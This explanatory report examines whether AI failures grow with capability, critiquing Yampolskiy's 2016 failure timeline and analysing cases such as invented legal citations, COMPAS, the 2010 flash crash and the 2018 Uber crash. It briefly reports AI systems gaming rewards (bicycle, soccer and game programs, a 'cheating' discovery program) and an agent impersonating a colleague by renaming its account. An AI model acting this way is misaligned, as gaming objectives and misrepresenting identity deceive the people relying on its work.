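# Reported AI failures, and whether they will become more frequent and more serious as AI grows more capable

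## What counts as an AI failure, and what it means for failures to grow

An AI failure is an event in which an AI system does not do what its developers built it to do, whether or not anyone is harmed. Face-recognition software has picked out the wrong person for arrest, and chatbots have invented facts that people then relied on. Researchers, journalists and public bodies keep lists of such events, and the lists are getting longer. In 2016 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, published a list going back to 1959 and predicted that failures would become more frequent and more serious as AI grew more capable.

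A growing list of AI failures might mean that more capable AI fails more often and does more harm, or only that more people are using AI or watching for its mistakes. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about material that AI invented, typically citations of cases that do not exist. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), the database held an estimated 712 decisions by late December 2025, about 90 percent of them written that year. That figure alone doesn't show whether chatbots were more likely to invent a case in 2025 than in 2023, because more litigants may have been using them and more judges may have been checking. With few exceptions, Charlotin includes only cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, so the count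 omits fake citations that no judge noticed.

### Errors, failures and incidents

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. Many errors never reach the user. For example, a program that misreads a date, detects the mismatch and reads the date again has made an error but has not failed.

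The same distinction applies to agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps with little human direction. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner, over the company chat, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Instead of looking Alex up, the agent renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner" and sent its question to somebody else. That decision was the fault. The agent then worked from the false premise that its question had reached Alex, which was the error. It spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply, and the run ended with nothing copied and no server running, which was the failure.

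Wang and colleagues then examined 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents work together. In 72 percent of the runs, the log contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure occurred, and in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it. A language model did the annotation, so the percentages are rough. Still, they suggest that an AI that got better at using such evidence could fail less often while making just as many errors.

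Fields differ in how they use the terms "fault" and "error". *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, which defines a fault as the manifestation of an error in software. Avižienis and colleagues instead put the fault before the error, though failure comes last in both schemes.

It is easy to state what a number-plate reader was built to do, but nobody can write a specification that covers every request to a chatbot. Avižienis and colleagues partly allow for this, since they say a system can also fail because its specification did not adequately describe its function. For chatbots, the test also has to include what a user could reasonably expect, which leaves room for judgment. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, define failure broadly. They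 include the Chinese software that blocks mention of the Tiananmen Square massacre on social media. They grant that it has exactly its intended effect, but count it as a failure because many Western observers would consider the consequences socially harmful. Under the definition above, that software works, so the harm it causes should be called something other than a failure.

An incident is a real-world event in which an AI system plays a part in harm or near harm, including harm that its user causes on purpose. Many failures harm nobody, and some incidents involve no failure. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so, such as a published attack method that nobody has used. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with a working AI system. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies a method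 from safety engineering to AI, avoids the word "accident" because it would exclude misuse.

A near miss is an event that would have done harm had conditions been a little different. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported incidents, and Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell its editors to count an event as a near miss only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. A robot moving dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power is a near miss, but if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the safeguard has worked and there is usually nothing to record.

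Near misses of this kind count as incidents in this report, but other authorities classify them differently. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, classifies them as hazards. The European Union's AI Act also defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. Two lists of the same events can therefore differ in length only because they define incidents differently.

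### Three test cases

In March 2023, lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury, filed a submission in a New York federal court that cited several decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, cited further decisions that did not exist. The chatbot failed when it produced the false cases, since anyone who asks for precedents expects real ones. The failure led to an incident when the lawyers filed those cases, and would not have done so if they had checked the citations and discarded them. *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel's order on sanctions, lists the harms that follow from such filings: the other side spends time and money exposing the deception, the court loses time, and the client may lose arguments based on genuine precedents. The lawyers were also a cause. Castel found that they had acted in bad faith, because they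 stood by the invented opinions after the court had questioned them.

Suppose a fraudster asks an image generator for a picture of a forged document, gets a good one and uses it to cheat somebody. The generator worked, but this is misuse and an incident. Atherton and McGregor classify scams that use a deepfake, a synthetic likeness of a real person, the same way. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites a $25.6 million scam that general-purpose AI helped to carry out. If the makers designed the generator to refuse such requests and it complied anyway, it also failed. Without such a safeguard, more capable AI could do more harm by making more convincing forgeries, even if failures did not increase.

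In the last case, a bolt shears in an industrial robot, the arm drops, and a worker dies. Any AI in the robot contributed nothing to the death. Atherton and McGregor ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, and here it would have. The definition of AI harm from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, requires a direct link between the harm and the behavior of an AI system. The AI Incident Database also publishes this definition.

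Some lists of AI failures include deaths caused by robots. Scott and Yampolskiy place hardware factors outside their scope, but they list the deaths of an operator, killed in or before 1984 by a 2,500-pound robot that came up behind him without warning, and a car-plant worker, whom a robot grabbed instead of a part and crushed. They say these deaths show a lack of consideration for people who share a space with machines. Whether the deaths were AI failures depends on whether the robots had any software that should have distinguished a person from a part. Counting them also affects the trend, because a list with several early deaths starts from a high level of harm, which makes any later rise look smaller.

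### What "capability" means

A narrow system is built for one kind of task, such as reading number plates, and cannot switch to another without redesign. A general system can do many kinds of task. A chatbot that drafts letters, writes code and answers legal questions is general in this sense, even if it does some of these tasks better than others. A superintelligent system is a hypothetical general system that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. Scott and Yampolskiy reserve the related term "artificial general intelligence" for human-like capability, which is a stricter standard than the definition of "general" used here. They consider it fairly uncontroversial that superintelligence would follow from human-like capability, if only because a machine could think many times faster than a person.

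Capability covers both the range of tasks a system can complete and their difficulty. Scott and Yampolskiy similarly define intelligence, following Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A common measure of difficulty is how long a task would take a person. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

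By definition, a system fails half the time on tasks of that length, however capable it has become. If people give new models longer tasks as soon as the models can complete some of them, the failure rate they experience may hardly change, even though every older task has become easier. A claim that newer systems fail more often, or less often, therefore has to specify the tasks.

### From real failures to reported ones

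Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, observe that a raw count of incidents mixes together how much people use AI, how often each use goes wrong, and how likely anyone is to report it. For failures the relation is:

**reported count = exposure × failure rate × reporting share**

Exposure is the amount of use, measured in miles, tasks, conversations or some other unit. The failure rate is failures divided by exposure, and the reporting share is the fraction of real failures that appear on the list.

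Suppose people use a system a million times in a year, it fails once in every thousand uses, and one failure in twenty is reported. That makes 1,000 failures, of which 50 are reported. Some years later, people use the system ten million times a year, it fails once in every two thousand uses, and one failure in ten is reported. Failures have risen fivefold, to 5,000, because use rose tenfold while the failure rate halved. Reported failures have risen tenfold, to 500, because the share reported also doubled. Anyone who had only the reports would see ten times as many failures, even though the system had become twice as reliable.

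Dividing harms by exposure can show whether a technology is getting safer. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* reports that air-travel fatalities per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970.

Comparable figures for AI are scarce, so Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate in how many US conversations about suicide or self-harm a chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had published the share of its weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, about 0.15 percent, and some data on how often its models answered such users badly. Mengesha and colleagues applied these figures to all chatbots. They estimated that relevant conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Harmful ones rose by two thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million, but fell from 60 percent to 33 percent of the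 total.

The absolute numbers are probably too high, because OpenAI had graded its models on conversations it considered challenging. The direction is also uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues give a probability of only 59 percent that use rose while harm per use fell, and about 10 percent that both rose. Over the same two years, the number of individual cases in the AI Incident Database that matched their question rose from two to six. Those numbers are very small, but a reader who saw only them would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

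The formula suits failures better than misuse. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers do not disclose how often they try and failed attempts go unreported. The formula also needs a rule for counting incidents. Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many. If a thousand companies build products on one general model and the same flaw appears in all of them, the count could be one or a thousand.

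### Three ways for failures to grow

"Failures will grow" can mean more failures in total, more failures per use, or more harm from the worst cases. Each can be true while the others are false. The invented figures below show three separate changes to the system in the earlier example.

| Scenario | Uses a year | Failures per 1,000 uses | Failures a year | Largest single loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
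| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| Only the total rises | 10,000,000 | 0.5 | 5,000 | $100,000 |
| Only the rate rises | 200,000 | 2 | 400 | $100,000 |
| Only the worst harm rises | 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 500 | $50 million |

The self-harm estimates fit the row in which only the total rises, at least on the two measures they cover. The rate can rise alone when most users abandon a system and those who stay use it for riskier work. Mengesha and colleagues call falling exposure with rising harm per use "concentrating". The worst harm can rise alone when people trust a more reliable system with more. For example, software that could only waste a clerk's time when it drafted payment instructions for approval can empty an account once it has authority to make the payments, even if it now errs half as often.

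In practice the total and the worst case are linked. If each failure has the same tiny chance of ending in catastrophe, five times as many failures make a catastrophe roughly five times as likely, even though no single failure has become more dangerous. A new record loss is therefore weak evidence that failures in general are becoming more severe.

More capable AI systems can fail at a lower rate and still produce more failures in total, because people use AI more when it can do more. A government deciding how many investigators to hire has reason to plan for the total, whatever its cause. A hospital deciding whether to replace an old model with a new one needs to know the failure rate on its own tasks and have some idea of the worst harm a single failure could cause.

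## The 2016 timeline and the prediction drawn from it

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) predicted from a list of only 16 cases that failures would become more frequent and more serious as AI grew more capable. It added that recovery might be impossible after a single failure of a superintelligent system, unlike after most security breaches. The second author, "M. S. Spellchecker", is apparently a joke, since the name is listed with a Microsoft address and the acknowledgments refer to a single author.

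The list includes only failures of the intelligence that a system was meant to show, which excludes accidents with other causes. It counts only the first occurrence of each kind of failure and omits failures caused by hacking or any other deliberate act.

| Period | Entries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1959–1983 | The General Problem Solver, an early reasoning program, could not solve real-world problems (1959); software built to make discoveries found a way to cheat (1982); an early-warning system reported a nuclear attack that was not happening (1983) | 3 |
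| 2010–2013 | Trading software caused a stock-market "flash crash" (2010); a digital assistant, told "call me an ambulance", took Ambulance to be the user's name (2011); image-recognition networks saw objects in visual noise (2013) | 3 |
| 2015 | An email tool wrote unsuitable replies; a factory robot grabbed and killed a man; photo software labeled black people as gorillas; a filter let adult content through | 4 |
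| 2016 | Software that predicts reoffending showed racial bias; video-game characters designed superweapons nobody had authorized; a patrol robot hit a child; a champion-level program for the board game Go lost a game; a self-driving car had a fatal crash; a Twitter chatbot turned abusive | 6 |

Three entries date from 1983 or before, three from 2010 to 2013, and ten from 2015 and 2016. The argument from the list to the prediction runs as follows:

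1. The timeline has an "exponential trend".
2. The entries support a generalization: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X."
3. A general system can do everything that narrow systems do. It will therefore fail in all the ways they fail, in combinations of those ways, and in new ways of its own.
4. Failures will therefore become more frequent and more severe in proportion to capability, and so will harm from AI that somebody has deliberately made malevolent.

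The list cannot support the last part of that prediction, because its rules exclude deliberate harm.

### What produced the curve

Exponential growth means doubling at a steady pace, but the running total of entries took 23 years to go from one to two and 28 years to go from two to four. It then reached eight within five years and sixteen about a year later. The paper does not fit a curve to these totals.

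Part of the flat stretch comes from omissions. The timeline has no entries between 1983 and 2010, yet elsewhere Yampolskiy and Spellchecker describe two failures from research published in those years. A program from 1998 that was learning to ride a bicycle toward a target rode in circles around it, and a soccer program from 1999 touched the ball repeatedly because it earned credit for possession. The paper also mentions spam filters that block important emails, faulty GPS directions, garbled machine translation and several other everyday failures. Each must have happened for a first time, but none has an entry.

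Recent events were also much easier to find. Nine of the ten entries from 2015 and 2016 cite news websites, and the tenth cites Google's Gmail blog. No such websites existed in 1959 or 1983. According to the acknowledgments, Yampolskiy's Facebook and Twitter contacts supplied examples, and people asked for examples probably think first of what they have read recently. When Scott and Yampolskiy assembled a new set of cases three years later, nearly all of them dated from 2016 to 2019, so they dropped chronological order as uninformative.

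Press attention has a similar effect. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021), which introduced the AI Incident Database, observes that incidents with more reports are typically more damaging, more sensational or both. McGregor adds that the lists individuals were then keeping were not comprehensive and reflected personal viewpoints. By January 2018 the press was publishing annual roundups, such as *Artificial ignorance* (Krauth, 2018), which picked the ten biggest AI failures of 2017. Anyone who builds a timeline from such roundups will find about ten failures a year, however many there really were.

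A made-up example shows how much these influences could matter. Suppose ten new kinds of AI failure appeared every year from 1959 to 2016. There would have been 250 by the end of 1983, and the three on the list would be about 1 percent of them. There would have been 20 in 2015 and 2016, and the ten on the list would be 50 percent. The increase in the share reported would produce the same timeline even though new kinds of failure appeared at a constant rate.

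A constant rate is hard to believe, and some of the rise is surely real, because nobody in 1983 had a phone assistant or a self-driving car that could fail in public. But that increase may reflect how many products companies had put on the market rather than how capable the products were, and the list can't be used to separate the two.

A more basic problem is that the first-occurrence rule prevents the list from showing whether failures are becoming more frequent, which is half of the prediction. A chatbot that insults one user and one that insults a million each add a single entry. The list therefore tracks the variety of failures, which can grow even as every kind of failure becomes rarer. Variety could also level off while failures multiplied, once most kinds had appeared.

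### Entries that do not fit the rules

The 2015 factory robot death breaks two of the rules. According to Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, fatal accidents with industrial robots go back to the early days of the technology and are not a direct consequence of the machines' intelligence. By that reasoning, the death doesn't belong on the list. It also wasn't the first of its kind, since Scott and Yampolskiy trace such deaths back to at least 1984.

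The flash crash only partly fits the rule against intentional causes. Scott and Yampolskiy attribute it to trading algorithms that could not cope with large volumes of malicious, strategically placed trades, so they classify it as both accidental and malicious.

The lost Go game is an odder entry, because the same paper names the program's victory over the world champion as a milestone in AI progress. The loss is literally a failure, since the program was built to win. But game-playing programs had been losing to people for decades, and only in 2016 was a Go program so strong that a single defeat made the news. People don't record a weak program's defeats because they expect them. As systems improve, people start to count as failures what they once took for granted, and a list of failures can grow for that reason alone.

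Without these three entries, the timeline has three entries up to 1983, two from 2010 to 2013, and eight from 2015 and 2016. Most entries still date from 2015 and 2016, so the lapses did not create that pattern.

The list gives even less support to the claim about severity, because it contains no measure of harm. The only two entries that mention a death are from 2015 and 2016, which fits the prediction. But the false nuclear alarm of 1983 could have caused far more harm than any later failure on the list, and some of the 2016 entries are minor, such as those about a lost board game and imaginary weapons.

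### The later versions of the list

The journal version, *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, appeared online in November 2018 and in print in March 2019. Yampolskiy (2018) calls it a first attempt to assemble a public data set of AI failures and repeats the prediction that they will steadily become more frequent and more serious. Scott and Yampolskiy describe this version as a timeline of several dozen failures whose frequency and severity rise exponentially. The list had grown a good deal in about two years, but it was compiled in the same way and has the same weaknesses. Some of its cases went into the AI Incident Database, to which Yampolskiy contributed. Incident 1 in the database, which McGregor credits to him, is the timeline's 2015 entry on adult content, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos.

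In 2020 Yampolskiy published a shorter version for general readers, Mind Matters' *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually*. It has 20 entries, the original 16 and four more:

- story-writing software that produced the "wrong" stories (1977)
- a medical system that rated patients with asthma as lower risk (2015)
- a program that exploited its reward signal to win a game without completing the course (2016)
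- a beauty-contest judge that marked down dark-skinned contestants (2016)

The list now has four entries up to 1983, three from 2010 to 2013, and 13 from 2015 and 2016. It has none after 2016, although the article came out four years after the original paper. If failures had been growing exponentially, most of the entries should have come from 2017 onward. The author did not add any from those years, so we can't infer anything about AI in that period from the gap.

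The 2020 article still describes the trend as exponential, and it adds that the timeline implicitly reflects "AI Winter", a period when interest in the field collapsed. That would explain some of the gap after 1983, because there was less AI around to fail, but it does not explain why the failures of 1998 and 1999 are missing. The bicycle program and the game-playing program that the update lists under 2016 were both rewarded for only part of what their designers wanted. Under the first-occurrence rule, that kind of failure should date from 1998 at the latest.

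The update also excludes failures that come from "bugs in code or mistakes in design". Read strictly, this rule would exclude the new game-playing entry as well, since that failure came from a badly designed reward.

### "Will eventually fail"

The generalization that a system "will eventually fail" is close to a theorem about probability. If a system has some fixed chance *p* of failing each time someone uses it, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as *n* grows, however small *p* is. A system that fails once in a thousand uses has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in its first thousand, and a system a thousand times more reliable has the same chance of failing at least once in its first million. The generalization is true of both systems, and it is equally true whether a technology's failure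 rate is falling or rising.

It also depends on *p* staying the same, or at least not falling too quickly. If a system has a 1 percent chance of failing in its first year, and engineers halve that chance every year, the chance that it ever fails is only about 2 percent. Some tasks can even be done perfectly. One of the milestones in the 2016 paper is that computers learned to play a perfect game of checkers in 2007. The hardware running such a program can break, but that would not be a failure of its intelligence.

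Few tasks are like checkers, and Yampolskiy later made the point more carefully. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he accepts that mathematical checking of software might make it 99.9 percent reliable, and more reliable still with more resources. But he says a system that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years will still cause a problem. That is about three billion billion decisions, so even one error in every billion billion would mean around three errors. The argument is sound, but it depends entirely on how much the system is used.

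### What a general system inherits

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker call general AI a superset of all narrow AIs and conclude that it will have a superset of their failures. This is hard to dispute if a kind of failure means an outcome, such as a mistranslated sentence, because any system that can translate can also make translation errors. The conclusion does not follow if a kind of failure means a mechanism. They cite an often-told case of a vision system that was supposed to recognize tanks but learned to recognize the backgrounds of the photographs. A general system that can also recognize tanks may have learned to do it another way.

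A general system can also inherit the ways narrow systems fail but fail less often. Suppose ten narrow systems each do a thousand tasks a year and get one in a hundred wrong, for a total of 100 failures. If a general system takes over all 10,000 tasks and gets one in a thousand wrong, it can still fail in all ten of the old ways, but it fails ten times a year. The combined failures that the paper expects could also become rarer. If a job needs all ten tasks in a row and any mistake spoils it, a chain of the narrow systems would ruin almost 10 percent of jobs and the general system about 1 percent.

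These numbers assume that the general system is better at each task, and Yampolskiy gives a reason to doubt that anyone could establish this. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he points out that engineers can test a narrow system because they know what the right answers look like and where the difficult cases lie. A general system has no such boundaries, so its testers don't even know what to test for. This is a better argument than the superset argument because it explains why failures might get past developers and reach users. Whether general systems actually fail more often on a given task has to be measured.

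### In proportion to capability

Taken literally, the prediction means that doubling capability doubles the frequency of failure. The paper gives no unit for capability, frequency or severity. Its closest thing to a record of capability is a list of ten AI milestones between 2004 and 2016. Only two of them are from the last two years of that period, when the number of failures rose sharply.

If frequency means the failure rate, it cannot keep pace with capability for long. A system that fails in 5 percent of uses can double that rate only four times before it nears 100 percent. If capability means the length of task that AI can complete, which doubles roughly every seven months by the estimate quoted earlier, a failure rate that kept pace would reach 100 percent in under three years. The total number of failures has no such limit and could keep pace if use grew fast enough.

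Yampolskiy's explanation concerns the size of failures more than their number. He says on the Lex Fridman Podcast that accidents are always "proportionate to capabilities": a program that plays tic-tac-toe can only lose at tic-tac-toe, and a spell checker can only misspell a word. He adds that he stopped collecting cases because there were too many. A system's capabilities plausibly limit the harm it can cause, but the harm depends just as much on what people connect it to. The early-warning system of 1983 was weak by the standards of 2016, but its mistake mattered because it could have led to a nuclear launch.

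Later work by Yampolskiy and others gives more weight to how widely people use AI. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) write in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that accidents are becoming more common as AI increases in "capability and ubiquity". *AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat*, a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), predicts that the damage from accidents will keep growing as hospitals, power plants and other critical systems adopt machine learning.

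Bianchi et al. (2023), in *Viewpoint*, reach a similar expectation without listing past cases. They apply Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled (trouble in one part spreads quickly to the others). AI systems are already complex, they argue, and will become tightly coupled as different algorithms interact directly, so a normal accident will eventually happen. On this view, two modestly capable systems that interact directly could be more dangerous than one very capable system on its own.

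### How the forecasts have fared

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker used the generalization to make eight specific forecasts. Joke-writing software would sometimes not be funny, sarcasm detectors would confuse sarcastic and sincere statements, and video-description software would misunderstand plots. Virtual worlds made by software might not be compelling. Sex robots would fail in their purpose or not stop in time. The 2020 version omits this forecast. AI doctors would misdiagnose some patients in ways that a real doctor would not. Employee-screening software would be systematically biased and so hire low performers. A Mars robot would misjudge its surroundings and fall into a crater.

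The hiring forecast has the clearest record, and it is half right. Scott and Yampolskiy report that Amazon's hiring AI was sexist, and Amazon abandoned the software, according to a review of 2018's failures in the AI Incident Database. Amazon did not deny using it to produce recommendations but said it had never used it to evaluate candidates. The case therefore confirms the bias but provides no evidence that biased software led anyone to hire low performers.

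Scott and Yampolskiy cite IBM's Watson, which recommended unsafe cancer treatments, and Live Science's *32 times artificial intelligence got it catastrophically wrong* includes chatbots that gave terrible medical advice. In both cases AI failed in a doctor's role, but the failures concerned treatment and advice, while the forecast was about diagnostic mistakes that a human doctor would not make. A report of bad advice also can't show that a human doctor would have avoided the mistake unless it includes a comparison. The asthma case in the 2020 list dates from 2015, before the forecast, though it may look like a better match.

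Most of the other forecasts could hardly have been wrong. A single unfunny joke would confirm that software will "occasionally" fail to be funny, and no evidence could refute the claim that virtual worlds "may not" be compelling. The Mars forecast names a definite event but sets no date, so it can never be proved wrong. None of the eight forecasts mentions a rate. If one had predicted that more capable diagnostic systems would misdiagnose a larger share of comparable patients, the result could have counted either for or against the growth prediction.

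## How narrow systems have failed

Studies of single failures can't test claims about how often systems fail, because investigators choose cases in which something went wrong and never see the uses in which nothing did. A well-documented case can show the steps that led a system to fail and how many of those steps were in the software. The cases below cover five recurring patterns, and some are better documented than others. Federal investigators reconstructed a 2018 car crash to the hundredth of a second, while the public knows little about the model that mislabeled a photograph in 2015.

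### Learning a stand-in for the target

In the 1990s, a US research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A doctor who followed the model would have sent patients with asthma home without the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

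The model correctly predicted what happened to patients under existing practice. The researchers needed to know how dangerous the illness would be without intensive care, which the hospital records did not show. They noticed the problem because this model produced readable rules. They also had a neural network that predicted deaths more accurately, but decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

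Software can also do harm by scoring well on a badly chosen objective. Scott and Yampolskiy list a Starbucks scheduling program that matched staffing to business needs hour by hour, which gave workers erratic and unpredictable shifts. A better optimizer would have followed demand more closely and might have made the shifts worse. The fault lay with whoever set an objective that ignored workers' need to plan their lives. Scott and Yampolskiy rate this failure as trivially preventable.

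### Inputs the designers did not foresee

A learned model can fail when its inputs differ from its training data. The Soviet false alarm of September 26, 1983 was much like this kind of failure, though it involved no machine learning. Engineers had made assumptions about what the sensors would detect, and those assumptions did not hold.

Soviet satellites watched American missile fields for the infrared glow of a launch. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the designers had the satellite view the fields from a very shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the reflected sunlight. That night the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up, which could happen near the equinox. High clouds, above much of the absorbing air, probably reflected bright sunlight into the sensors. The system reported one launch, then four more.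 Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess, but the Soviet Union apparently later added a satellite that viewed the same fields from a very different angle, which fits the explanation.

Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Chatham House, a British research institute, reconstructed his reasoning, mainly from later interviews with him. Readings from other satellites in the system matched the warning, and bad weather ruled out a visual check. The console gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which made Petrov suspicious because he didn't think the system could be that certain under those conditions. He had no confirmation from radar, and he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He reported a false alarm, although he later said he had put the odds at 50/50.

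The sensors and software produced the false warning, but the Soviet military had rushed the system into service and connected it to a nuclear command on high alert. There were other barriers to a launch besides Petrov. The warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, and Soviet policy was probably to launch only once an attack had begun, rather than on a warning, so nobody can say how close the false alarm came to causing a launch.

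### Skewed data and disputed fairness

In 2015 Google's photo software labeled two black people as gorillas. Scott and Yampolskiy attribute the error to a lack of training data and to implicit bias, but they don't say what the training data contained. Google had released the product without a test that would have caught the error. It apologized and later blocked the label. Blocking it prevented a repeat of the insult, but isn't evidence that the model had become better at recognizing dark-skinned people.

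The 2016 dispute over COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, was partly about what counts as a failure. The news organization ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who had not reoffended within two years, the software had rated about 45 percent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate regardless of race.

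Both can be true at once. Let *b* be the share of a group that reoffends, *s* the share of reoffenders whom the software flags as high risk, and *v* the share of flagged people who do reoffend. The share of non-reoffenders whom the software wrongly flags is then:

**false positive rate = s × b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v**

Suppose the software flags 60 percent of reoffenders in two groups of 1,000 people, and 60 percent of the people it flags in each group reoffend. In a group where 500 people reoffend, it flags 300 of them and 200 others, who make up 40 percent of the non-reoffenders. In a group where 200 reoffend, it flags 120 of them and 80 others, who make up 10 percent of the non-reoffenders. Someone who does not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can equalize all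 three measures across them: the share of reoffenders flagged, the share of flagged people who reoffend, and the share of non-reoffenders flagged.

Scott and Yampolskiy describe COMPAS simply as biased against black people. Whether it failed depends on which kind of equality its buyers should have required. A more accurate model would reduce the conflict between kinds of equality but wouldn't settle which one to require. Another problem is that courts record arrests and convictions rather than crimes, so if the police watch one group more closely, a model will learn partly where the police have been looking.

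### Programs that interact faster than people can step in

At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used an automated program that aimed to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The company had sold as many contracts once before, over more than five hours, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price into account.

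High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they built up about 3,300 contracts and then aggressively sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. Trades among these firms added to the volume without adding lasting demand. Because the fund's program set its pace by volume, more trading made it sell faster. During the 36 minutes of the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day.

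By 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day, and the price had fallen 5.1 percent in 13 minutes. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover. But the trouble had already spread to individual shares, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

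The fund's program did what its users had told it to do. They had in effect used volume as a stand-in for the number of willing buyers, much as the pneumonia model used past deaths as a stand-in for danger. In their report, excerpted in the blog post *sec cftc issues report on may 6 2010* (2010), the regulators warn that high volume is not necessarily a reliable sign that a market can absorb more sales.

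High-frequency traders were less to blame for the crash than much of the public assumed. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) conclude from records of individual trades that these firms worsened the crash but did not cause it. In a later version, Kirilenko and colleagues add that the firms' trading pattern did not change as prices fell. Behavior that was nearly harmless on a calm day did damage when a very large seller was in the market, and testing each program alone would probably have missed this.

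Deliberate manipulation may also have contributed, since US prosecutors later charged a trader with placing deceptive orders in the same market that day. Thirteen minutes was enough time for somebody at the fund to switch the program off, but not for traders across the market to work out what was happening.

### People who supervise or trust a system badly

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's records of the crash. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

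| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no path; saw no conflict |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Predicted that it would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Same two predictions |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
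| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly ahead | Recognized an emergency; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, directly ahead | Sounded an alarm; planned to slow gradually |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough. But every time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Its designers had programmed it to wait a second after detecting an emergency before braking hard, because they worried about false alarms. They had also programmed it not to brake hard if a collision was unavoidable, although hard braking would have softened the impact.

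Uber had removed other protections. It had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. When a British testing group reproduced the crash with a dummy, a standard Volvo of the same model either stopped in time or slowed considerably. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the operator-facing camera.

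The operator was streaming a video on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She told investigators that she had been watching the car's own display and, according to an early NTSB report, that she had not been using either of her phones. Phone records and data from the display contradicted her. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash.

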